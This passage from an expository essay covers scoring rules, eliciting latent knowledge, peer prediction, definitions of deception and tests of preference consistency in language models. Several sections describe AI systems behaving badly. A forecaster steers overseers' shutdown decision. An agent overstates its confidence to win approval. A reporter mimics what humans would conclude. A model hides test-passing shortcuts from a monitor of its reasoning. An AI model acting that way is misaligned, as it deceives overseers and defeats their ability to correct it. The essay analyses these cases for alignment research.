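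The drawback is that this rule penalizes a small misreport over three million times as much when the true chance is 80 percent as when it is 20 percent. A model trained this way might learn very little about low-probability events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the penalties vary exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule makes the error arbitrarily small, and when the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to it.

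### Removing the reward for influence

One remedy is to train the forecaster to ignore its own influence. It chooses the best forecast as if the current probability were fixed, then chooses again after people react. In the fuel example, a forecaster that starts at 5 percent moves to 16.3, then 19.1, then 19.8, and approaches the honest 20 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several standard training methods end at honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Which honest forecast they reach can depend on where they start. In the bank example, repeated updating leads to 0.1 from any forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any forecast above it.

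Another remedy is to change the score. If the true probability is q, the expected squared error of a report r is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term rewards a forecaster for making the world more predictable, so Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts by an unbiased estimate of the first term alone. For example, if the same forecast leads to two independent outcomes x and y, each either 0 or 1, then (r − x)(r − y) equals (r − q)² on average. However, a forecast of a bank run usually has only one outcome.

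Officials could instead ask for two forecasts of Covid cases, one with social distancing and one without. If the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision, the probabilities being forecast don't depend on what the forecaster says. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition blocks every route from forecast to outcome. But the officials will choose by comparing the two forecasts, so the forecaster has the same reason to lie as the expert advising on A and B. The three solutions to that problem each change a different assumption.

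### Taking every action with some probability

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that the principal always takes the best-looking action. Suppose he takes the action with the higher forecast with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, then divides the expert's squared error by the probability of the action he took. An honest expert's expected penalty is

0.99 × 0.25/0.99 + 0.01 × 0.09/0.01 = 0.34.

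The probabilities cancel, so she can't reduce her penalty by changing which action he favours. Reporting 0.05 for A would raise the penalty to about 0.54. Chen and colleagues compare the method to marking by a teaching assistant who has time for only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

They proved that some such randomization is necessary if honesty about every action is to be the expert's unique best policy, however the principal chooses among the actions, because an expert has no reason to be accurate about an action that the principal will never take. They also characterized every payment rule that makes honesty the unique best policy. Each comes from a strictly convex function of the whole table of forecasts, as in the theorem for a single forecast, but the part that depends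 on the outcome is divided by the probability of the action taken.

The principal must therefore be willing to risk every action on the list, however bad, which makes this a poor way to learn about catastrophic actions. He can make the risk as small as he likes, but the payments grow as the risk shrinks. For an action he takes one time in a million, he has to multiply the score by a million.

### Paying the expert in shares

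Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give up symmetry instead. The expert recommends an action, the principal always follows the recommendation, and the payment depends on how much utility he gets. Let m be the expected utility she reports and y the utility he actually receives. If he has no private information, and apart from some edge cases, the payments that make an honest recommendation and an honest forecast optimal are exactly those of the form

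F(m) + F′(m)(y − m),

where F is convex and its slope is never negative. If the slope is always positive, she also does strictly worse by recommending an inferior action. This is the same tangent formula as for ordinary forecasts, with expected utility in place of probabilities and an additional condition on the slope.

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the formula as a sale of shares in the principal's project. Each share pays a dollar per unit of utility, and the price rises as the expert buys more. She buys until the price reaches what she thinks a share is worth, so her purchase reveals the expected utility. Because she owns shares, she wants the project to succeed.

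For example, let F(m) = m², and let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The expert expects a payment of 0.25 if she recommends A and 0.01 if she recommends B, so she recommends A. Her payment is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus the squared error of her forecast. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model to state its confidence.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, with more than two outcomes, a proper payment can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected utility, not about details such as the probability of a particular outcome. Any extra reward for predicting such details would sometimes lead the expert to recommend an action because its results were easy to predict. The condition on the slope also means that no expert may profit from the project's failure, so a market built on these rules would have to ban short-selling.

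This is hard to apply to AI mainly because the principal has to measure his utility. If people could do that reliably for everything they care about, they would have much less need for honest forecasts about the details. An AI adviser rewarded this way might also recommend actions that change what the principal values or reports.

### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) keeps a symmetric rule and a principal who doesn't randomize, but adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster is paid her own score minus her rival's, or minus the average of her rivals' scores if there are several. The principal takes the action that gets the most favourable forecast from any forecaster.

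Suppose two forecasters both know that the true probabilities are 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, and both report them. The principal takes B, and both payments are zero. If one forecaster reported 0.5 for A instead, the principal would take A, and that forecaster would expect to lose to her honest rival by (0.5 − 0.05)² = 0.2025. Exaggerating the probability for B doesn't help either, because a forecaster who reports 0.6 for B expects to lose to an honest rival by 0.25. Neither forecaster gains by steering the principal towards a predictable action, because that raises both scores equally.

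Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and all the forecasters report honestly on that action. They have no reason to lie about the other actions, though their forecasts for those can still contain some inaccuracy. If there are two forecasters and the principal's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, the principal can average their forecasts instead of using the most favourable one.

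Hudson also proved a uniqueness theorem, which shows that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum. More than one mechanism still qualifies, since the underlying proper score and the principal's way of combining forecasts can vary. But the theorem suggests that developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

The proofs assume that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose both know that A has a 0.5 chance of success, but only the first knows that B's chance is 0.45, while the second thinks it is 0.2. If both are honest, the principal takes A and neither forecaster gains. If the first reports 0.51 for B, the principal takes B, and the first forecaster expects to win 0.25² − 0.06² = 0.0589. The principal's chance of success falls by five percentage points because the first forecaster could gain from her rival's ignorance. Using two copies of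 one model makes such differences less likely, but it doesn't help if the model is mistaken.

Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where training rewarded models for influencing the principal's choice. Models trained only for accuracy made better forecasts for the chosen action, but their forecasts across all actions improved early on and then became much worse. The principal's utility stopped rising at the same point. With zero-sum training, overall accuracy and utility both kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the principal. Making two varied forecasts from the same model compete removed this behaviour faster and more completely than removing the reward for it.

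### True forecasts that hide what matters

An adviser can also steer a decision without giving any false probabilities, by choosing which outcomes to distinguish. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, consider a principal deciding whether to replace some software. The numbers in the column headings are his utilities.

| | Exceeds target (10) | Meets target (9) | Minor failure (5) | Major failure (0) |
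|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep old software | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Deploy new software | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The old software has an expected utility of 7.6 and the new 7.45, so the principal should keep the old. Suppose the adviser merges the last two columns into "failure", which has probability 0.30 for the old software and 0.25 for the new. If the principal assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, he values a failure at 2.5. The old software then seems to be worth 7.1 and the new about 7.8, so he deploys the new one.

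Ideally, the adviser would give the simplest list of outcomes that omits nothing relevant to the decision. Hudson and colleagues proved that no payment to a single adviser can guarantee this for every way the principal might decide. When no detail matters, the adviser will give the simplest possible list only if that list pays best. But if it always pays best, the adviser will also give it when it omits something important.

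Their solution is again a second adviser, who can split the first adviser's categories further. Both advisers have a reason to keep the list of categories simple, but if a split changes the principal's decision, the second adviser gains more than the first could gain by keeping the list simple. In equilibrium, the first adviser gives the simplest list for which no further split would change the principal's decision, and the second repeats it.

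In one experiment, language models chose unit tests to help a weaker model decide which of two programs was better. When Claude Opus 5 was given an explanation of the payment scheme, it chose fewer tests and the weaker model decided more accurately than when Opus was given ordinary requests for short, relevant lists. Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models on a version of the scheme. Six learned to give fewer tests, and in most cases the accuracy of the decisions changed little.

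### Advisers who steer their overseers

An AI that only makes forecasts can still have an incentive to influence its overseers' decisions, though it seems easier to control than one that acts. Suppose overseers ask such an AI how likely a software agent's project is to succeed, and shut the agent down if the answer is below 0.3. The true chance is 0.5 if the agent keeps running and zero if they shut it down. Under squared error, an honest adviser expects a penalty of 0.25. An adviser that reports 0.2 for a continued run and 0 after a shutdown gets the agent switched off and receives no penalty. If the results of shutdown were harder to predict than those of continuing, the adviser would instead gain by keeping the agent running. The adviser's objective gives no weight to shutdown itself in either case, yet the adviser interferes with the overseers' decision in the ways that the second and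 third conditions of Soares and colleagues forbid.

An agent that reports its own confidence to get permission to act has a more direct conflict of interest. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are rewarded both for accurate confidence and for acting without human approval. Suppose such an agent is penalized by the squared error of its stated confidence, gets a reward of 0.05 if its overseer lets it act, and must report at least 0.9 to get permission. If its true chance of success is 0.8, reporting 0.9 adds only 0.01 to its expected penalty, so it overstates its confidence. It would do the same whenever its true chance of success is between about 0.68 and 0.9.

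An overseer who knows what approval is worth to the agent can try to compensate with a stricter threshold. If approval were worth 0.01, the agent would overstate its confidence by at most 0.1, so requiring a report of 1 would exclude tasks with less than a 0.9 chance of success. If approval were worth 0.05, even that threshold would let through tasks with a 0.78 chance.

Lovén and colleagues proved that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, state its confidence accurately and act without approval when some tasks exceed its reliable competence. One of their remedies is to have one system request permission and another state the confidence. They tested five hypotheses in 540 configurations of an experiment that selected the best of several model outputs, and the results agreed with all five. The experiment shows what selection for such a reward produces, but not how often developers'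 training contains one.

Ordinary training on historical data doesn't reward a model for influencing events, because its forecasts can't change past outcomes. Hudson gives several ways the behaviour might still arise. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or generalize badly once its forecasts start to affect the world. Competition might also favour forecasters whose influence makes their forecasts come true. The risk is greater when developers train a model on the results of decisions that its own forecasts have shaped. Hudson's corrigibility transformation has a related weakness. It relies on predictions of what would happen if the agent refused updates, but an agent that always accepts updates never produces the outcomes needed to check those predictions.

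## Honesty when nobody can check the answer

When nobody can ever check an answer, scoring rules don't apply. We can judge whether such an answer is honest only by comparing it with the system's beliefs, so an axiom for honesty needs an account of what those beliefs are.

### Working out beliefs from choices

Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities from its choices, but those probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize has the same utility whatever else happens.

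Suppose a homeowner is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if her house floods this year and a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The obvious conclusion is that she thinks the chance of a flood is 0.5. But she might think it is only 0.2, and expect each dollar to matter four times as much after a flood, when she will have repairs to pay for. The tickets are then worth 0.2 × 4 and 0.8 × 1, which are equal. If a ticket pays x dollars after a flood and y dollars otherwise, its value is

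0.5x + 0.5y on the first account and 0.2(4x) + 0.8y on the second.

The second value is always 1.6 times the first, so the two accounts rank all such tickets the same way. Her choices determine only the product of each state's probability and the value of money in that state. They satisfy Savage's axioms, so his theorem gives her a probability of 0.5 even if she believes 0.2.

Scoring rules have the same problem. If she pays a quadratic penalty in dollars, her best report is 0.5, because losing a dollar matters four times as much to her after a flood as it does otherwise.

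Economists have studied what can be proved without Savage's assumption. In *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, Wakker and Zank (1999) drop his fourth axiom, under which the event an agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. They get an additive representation like that of conjoint measurement, with a separate function for each state. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler find that the probabilities are not unique, and give a separate economic argument for selecting one set.

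More evidence can settle the matter. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* also considers preferences between lotteries that specify how likely each state is, which lets it derive a unique probability for the states in which the agent cares which prize it gets. For example, we could ask the homeowner which ticket she would prefer if a coin toss decided whether her house flooded. Her answer would reveal that money matters more to her after a flood. But nobody can arrange that coin toss, so we would have to trust her answer, and her honesty is what we wanted to establish. Developers could simulate the coin toss for an AI system, but the system would have to believe the odds they gave it.

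Even a unique probability function might not describe what an agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that an agent's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms and still have little to do with its actual beliefs.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Savage's agent also never makes mistakes in pursuing its goals. A chess player who leaves her queen undefended may want to win and have missed the threat, or she may want to lose and be playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't distinguish such explanations.

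The model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which is a complete pattern of behaviour. The pair explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every R can be paired with a planner that explains π, because one planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Observing behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reliably identify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann explain behavior with a pair, a planner and a reward function, and measure the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Since we can compute the person's policy, π, from any pair that explains it, no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines a planner that always produces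 π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases contains more information than either pair, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also gives an explanation that is about equally simple but has the opposite goals.

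This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language designed for the purpose could express the realistic account in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people value or how they reason, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

The same problem affects beliefs. Someone who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may expect rain, or may just like carrying it. The theorem assumes we can observe only behaviour, but engineers can also examine an AI system's internal computations.

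### Two reporters with the same training reward

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how engineers might use this access. In their example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast this correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its internal state. The engineers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

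People can train a reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters do well on those cases. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage and the plan, and says that.

If people label all 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters score 1,000. If people mislabel ten, the translator scores 990, but the simulator still scores 1,000 because it makes the same mistakes as they do. The reporters give different answers when tampering would fool people, but the developers have no reliable labels for those cases.

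Better-informed labels help only up to a point. The person who plans a theft can label it correctly even if it would fool other people watching, and AI assistants could teach people more about how the vault works. But a reporter could then simulate the best-informed human, and would still miss tampering that relied on something no human understood.

Developers could instead impose conditions on how the reporter arrives at its answers. Christiano and colleagues propose several, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes others from a contest that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The table lists seven of the conditions.

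| Condition on the reporter | Why it might favour the translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It is simple | The simulator contains a whole model of human reasoning | Translating a very large predictor's state may be even more complex |
| It is fast | The simulator has to reason as a human would about every question | That reasoning may be quick in the training cases |
| It uses early stages of the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before the final footage | It may be clear that people will notice nothing before it is clear whether the thief will succeed |
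| Its answers are consistent across cases | The simulator reports tampering in one case and not in a nearly identical one where it is hidden | A reporter can learn to pass whatever checks people are able to make |
| Its answers vary with hidden events | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same | A reporter can use the hidden state to choose at random among stories that fit the footage |
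| Its answers help another AI | True answers contain information about the hidden state | A reporter can encode that information in its wording |
| Similar situations get similar answers | The simulator's answer changes abruptly when a thief becomes just too quick for the camera | The predictor may represent similar situations very differently |

These failures are hypothetical. They show that none of the conditions guarantees a translator, not that ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues thought that the speed and consistency conditions might still be made to work. For example, some set of training cases might make simulation slow enough for the speed condition to rule it out. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution exists for even the worst case.

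They also have no formal definition of "knowledge". They rely on cases in which it seems obvious that the predictor knows something, for example because a feature of its computation tracks the theft and improves its forecasts. This is a reasonable way to look for counterexamples, but without a definition, "reports what it knows" isn't yet precise enough to be an axiom.

### Comparing reports with one another

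Peer prediction rewards people for honest reports without checking the truth or observing what anyone believes. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. Suppose two raters judge whether an AI's argument is sound, and nobody else can check. Half of all such arguments are sound, and each rater independently judges correctly 80 percent of the time. A rater who thinks an argument is sound expects the other to call it sound with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For a rater who thinks it is unsound, that probability is 0.32.

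The organizer therefore treats "sound" as a forecast of 0.68 that the other rater will say "sound", and "unsound" as a forecast of 0.32, then applies the quadratic penalty. If the other rater is honest, an honest report has an expected penalty of about 0.22 and a dishonest one about 0.35. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither rater can gain by changing strategy if the other stays honest.

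It is also an equilibrium for both raters to call every argument sound. Each then gets a penalty of (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.10, which is lower than the penalty for honest raters, and neither has to read anything.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy that pays raters for how often they agree on the same argument, minus how often their reports on different arguments match. Honest raters agree 68 percent of the time on the same argument and 50 percent on different ones, so they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Raters who always say "sound" match every time in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

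But the raters could still coordinate on something irrelevant that they can both see. If half the arguments are longer than a page, and both raters call those sound and the rest unsound, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown raised this kind of objection in 2016 and recommended occasional checks by a trusted evaluator instead.

The objection is especially serious for AI systems because two copies of a model may respond to the same irrelevant feature without communicating. Two human simulators would also agree with each other perfectly, so developers can't use peer prediction to tell them from direct translators.

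In the original method, the organizer must know the probabilities to turn reports into forecasts. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes this requirement. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn a score for accurate predictions. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do.

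In a large group of honest raters like the two above, 80 percent call a sound argument sound, but the share they predict is about 58 percent. A rater who thinks an argument is sound expects to score 0.13 by saying so and −0.43 by denying it. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in large groups whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have observed.

Uninformative equilibria exist here too. If the scores for answers and predictions have equal weight, they always add up to zero across the group. Everyone could give the same answer and predict that everyone else will, and their average score would be zero, the same as if they had all been honest.

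### Two impossibility claims about truthful AI

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, studies incentives inside a single model. He treats its components, such as attention heads, as bidders who compete to influence its answer, and considers four conditions:

- Truthfulness: reporting its knowledge accurately is each component's best strategy, whatever the others report.
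- Information conservation: the components' credits and charges add up to zero.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the model gives the best answer its available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that, under some technical assumptions, no mechanism meets all four conditions when every component has a claim to the same relevant fact.

To see why, suppose there are two components, and the answer is worth 1 if at least one of them reports the fact and 0 if neither does. Under truthfulness and optimality, the credits can balance only if this value is the sum of two terms, each depending on only one component's report. Then the value when both report plus the value when neither does would equal the sum of the two values when only one does. Here the first total is 1 + 0 and the second is 1 + 1, so the credits can't balance.

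Karpowicz acknowledges that the proof doesn't use participation. The conflict disappears if truthfulness only has to be best on average, or if a single answer can express all the relevant truth.

The conditions don't capture honesty. In the two-component case, the model is honest if both components encode something true and the model outputs it, even though the credits don't balance. Every component could also pass accurate information to the rest of the model while the model lied to its user. Developers train all the components together to minimize a single loss, so they have no obvious need to balance the credits.

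A second theorem concerns averaging forecasts. Suppose two components give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and it happens. Their logarithmic penalties average 0.40, but the penalty for their average forecast of 0.7 is 0.36. This gap comes from the curvature of the penalty, and it would appear even if both components and the model were honest. Karpowicz interprets it as excess confidence, though not as proof that an answer is false. However, 0.7 is exactly the average of the two components' confidence.

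Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can meet three other conditions:

- Accuracy: the system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- Trust: some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

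The simplest version of the proof concerns a system that predicts whether programs will eventually stop. Someone writes a program that asks the system whether the program itself will stop. If the system answers that it will, the program runs forever. Otherwise the program stops at once. An accurate system can't answer that the program will stop, because that answer would be false. So the program does stop, and anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove it. The system can't give this answer, so it fails the third condition.

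We could do the same to a person by asking, "Will you respond to this with anything other than 'yes'?" She would be wrong whether she said "yes" or "no". If she is always accurate, she will stay silent, and a friend who trusts her can work out that the correct answer is "yes". This doesn't make her dishonest or worse at reasoning than her friend.

The theorem doesn't show that capable systems have to lie, because the system can honestly decline to answer. Given room for a longer answer, it could also say, "If I am accurate, the program stops." Accuracy, like Nayebi's truthfulness objective, is a condition on truth rather than honesty, and a system that refuses every question counts as accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that give calibrated probabilities, but calibration isn't the same as honesty either.

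### Defining deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception by how agents behave, without examining their internal states. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A speaker deceives a listener about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- The speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision.
- The listener falsely believes the proposition.
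- The speaker doesn't believe it.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

In their main example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an enemy who sees only this choice then decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets a payoff of 2 for avoiding an attack and a payoff of 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy would attack only if the army retreated.

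A weak army that defends is deceiving the enemy. The enemy acts as though the army is strong, and would have attacked if it had seen the army was weak. The army also meets the test for intention, because it would have retreated if it were certain the enemy wouldn't attack.

The definition covers misleading behaviour that involves no false statement, which is a clear advantage over a ban on false claims. But its test for belief depends on behaviour, and the army always defends, whether it is strong or weak. Oddly, the army therefore counts as believing neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although it can see which is true. The third condition holds, but we have no belief with which to compare the army's signal. We can thus use the definition to identify deception without learning what an honest report would have been. A lie that nobody believes also doesn't count as deception, although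 the liar is plainly dishonest.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to prevent deception. One trains the speaker as if it couldn't influence the listener. The other checks each new policy and rejects it if it is deceptive. In a game where the speaker was an army, both methods made it honest. In a second game, the speaker could earn rewards only by telling the listener about a hidden number, so the first method left it with nothing to learn. The checking method still worked, but it tests every possible situation, which isn't feasible for a language model.

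### A penalty for admitting shortcuts

A model can also mislead people by leaving something out, and training can encourage this. Suppose developers want a model to stop taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, so they penalize it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many and not mentioning them.

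If the model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks both before and after this training, but mentions 30 of them in its reasoning before and only 10 after, someone who reads only the reasoning will think shortcuts have fallen by two thirds. As with the human simulator, training has rewarded what looks good to the grader. By Ward and colleagues' definition, this is deception only if the model leaves the shortcuts out to influence what the developers do. A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent the omissions, because the model can leave out a shortcut without writing anything false.

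## Do trained models satisfy the axioms?

A theorem about agents that satisfy certain axioms applies to a trained system only if that system satisfies them. A test can show whether a model's choices fit an axiom under the test's conditions. Showing that they still fit in deployment takes more evidence, and showing that the axiom explains the model's behavior takes even more. Psychologists faced the same difficulties when they tested the axioms on people, and they still disagree about the best-known experiment more than fifty years later.

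### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce intransitive choices reliably. He used five gambles, labeled a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had a probability 1/24 higher, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw each probability as the black part of a disc, so they couldn't calculate average payoffs.

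Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff when the probabilities differed only slightly, but the higher probability when they differed a lot. Someone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose choices tended to be intransitive. Over five weeks, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose e over a 85 percent of the time.

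Because people don't always repeat their choices, Tversky tested a probabilistic version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated this, and Tversky calculated that five of the violations were statistically significant. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

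Tversky selected both the people and the gambles, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with these gambles, but 6 did when he doubled the differences in probability.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his significance test. With the correct distribution, only one participant's violation was significant. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) used more accurate methods in *Violations of transitive preference* and found that three participants' violations were significant.

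Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raise a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the nearest of three places, A, B and C. Her rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Her preferences are transitive every day, but her choices over a term form a Condorcet cycle, with days instead of voters. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

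They therefore ask whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. With up to five options, this is possible exactly when, for any three of them,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The student described above chose a over c 70 percent of the time, c over e 60 percent and a over e 15 percent, which gives 1.15, above the limit of 1. With only 20 choices per pair, an excess of this size could be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that a mixture fitted the choices of at least six of Tversky's eight participants. According to Ranyard and colleagues, a later Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against a mixture for three of them. So a few people probably have intransitive preferences over these gambles, but the evidence is much weaker than Tversky's original figures suggest.

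### Cycles in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They presented pairs in both orders and pooled the answers. The chance that preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1 percent for the largest. They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and it predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

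Tversky's own gambles gave less clear-cut results. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested these and similar gambles on 20 open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters. They presented five sets of gambles in six formats, making 30 tests per model, and recorded the probability each model gave each answer. A model passed a test only if no three gambles in the set violated weak stochastic transitivity. Models passed between 9 and 30 tests. Of the cycles, 222 ran in the direction Tversky's rule would produce and 108 ran in the opposite direction.

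These findings are compatible. Three outcomes drawn at random usually differ a lot in value, whereas Tversky designed his gambles to be close in value. A low rate of cycles in random triples is therefore weak evidence that cycles are rare when the options are close.

The format and context of a question also affect how often models pass. The models in Song and colleagues' study passed 78 percent of the tests that gave probabilities as percentages and 70 percent of those that used fractions. When 12 of the models could see their last ten choices, their average number of passes fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. This is a bad sign for agents, which usually work with a long record of their past actions.

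The order in which options are presented can create a cycle unrelated to preference. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If an experimenter presents the pairs as (x, y), (y, z) and (z, x), the model will appear to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the experimenter presents each pair in both orders and averages the results, each option is chosen 50 percent of the time. The model then passes the test of weak stochastic transitivity without having shown any preference.

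Randomness can hide violations in a similar way. Raising a model's temperature setting makes its answers more random by moving all its choice probabilities towards 50 percent. In Song and colleagues' tests, this raised the average number of passes on the mixture condition from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. They attribute the increase to the arithmetic effect of this shift rather than to more coherent preferences.

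Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to rule out such effects. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. They used four wordings and both orders of the options, then repeated the analysis within a single wording and order. They tested a stronger condition than Tversky's. If a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. Every model violated this condition on every task by more than chance would explain.

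They conclude that no single ranking plus random noise can explain the choices, and propose a mixture of rankings instead, as Regenwetter and colleagues did for people. In the runaway car case, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, but DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings.

The conclusion is too strong, because the test assumes that the noise is equally large for every item. Mazeika and colleagues let the amount of noise differ between outcomes. Suppose a, b and c have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for a and b but 5 for c. The model will then choose a over b 92 percent of the time, b over c 58 percent and a over c only 65 percent. These choices violate the stronger condition even though they follow a single ranking and contain no cycle.

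A mixture of rankings need not reflect a mixture of values either. Chawla and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings for city populations, where there is a correct answer, so some of the variety may be different ways of guessing.

### Completeness and expected utility

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. They found that larger models had clearer preferences and kept to them when the presentation changed. But the models had to answer "A" or "B", a design that Regenwetter and colleagues criticize in experiments on people because it imposes completeness on every recorded choice.

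If a model chooses each of two options half the time, it may be indifferent or it may have a preferential gap. An experimenter could find out which by improving one option slightly and asking again, but none of these studies did. Decisive answers on most pairs show that any gaps are rare, but don't rule them out.

To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model's choices implied for a lottery with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference shrank as models grew, including when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for example of who would win an election. This tests what the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms jointly imply rather than any one of them. A small average error is also compatible with choices like those in the Allais paradox, because the options there are close in value and a slight departure from expected utility is enough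 to produce such choices.

A demanding test of a utility scale is whether two ways of measuring it agree. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms: how much the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between two offers.

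Suppose a model answers that someone would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another. If both cost $250, the second could become $80 more expensive before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers $40 when asked directly how large that increase could be, its answers are inconsistent, even though the person prefers the second flight under both. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, which remained after they averaged over repeated answers.

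The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they have already spent, so some of the disagreement might come from that assumption. The test also measures only a model's estimates of somebody else's preferences, and a model could be bad at these estimates and still have consistent preferences of its own.

### Do these preferences affect what models do?

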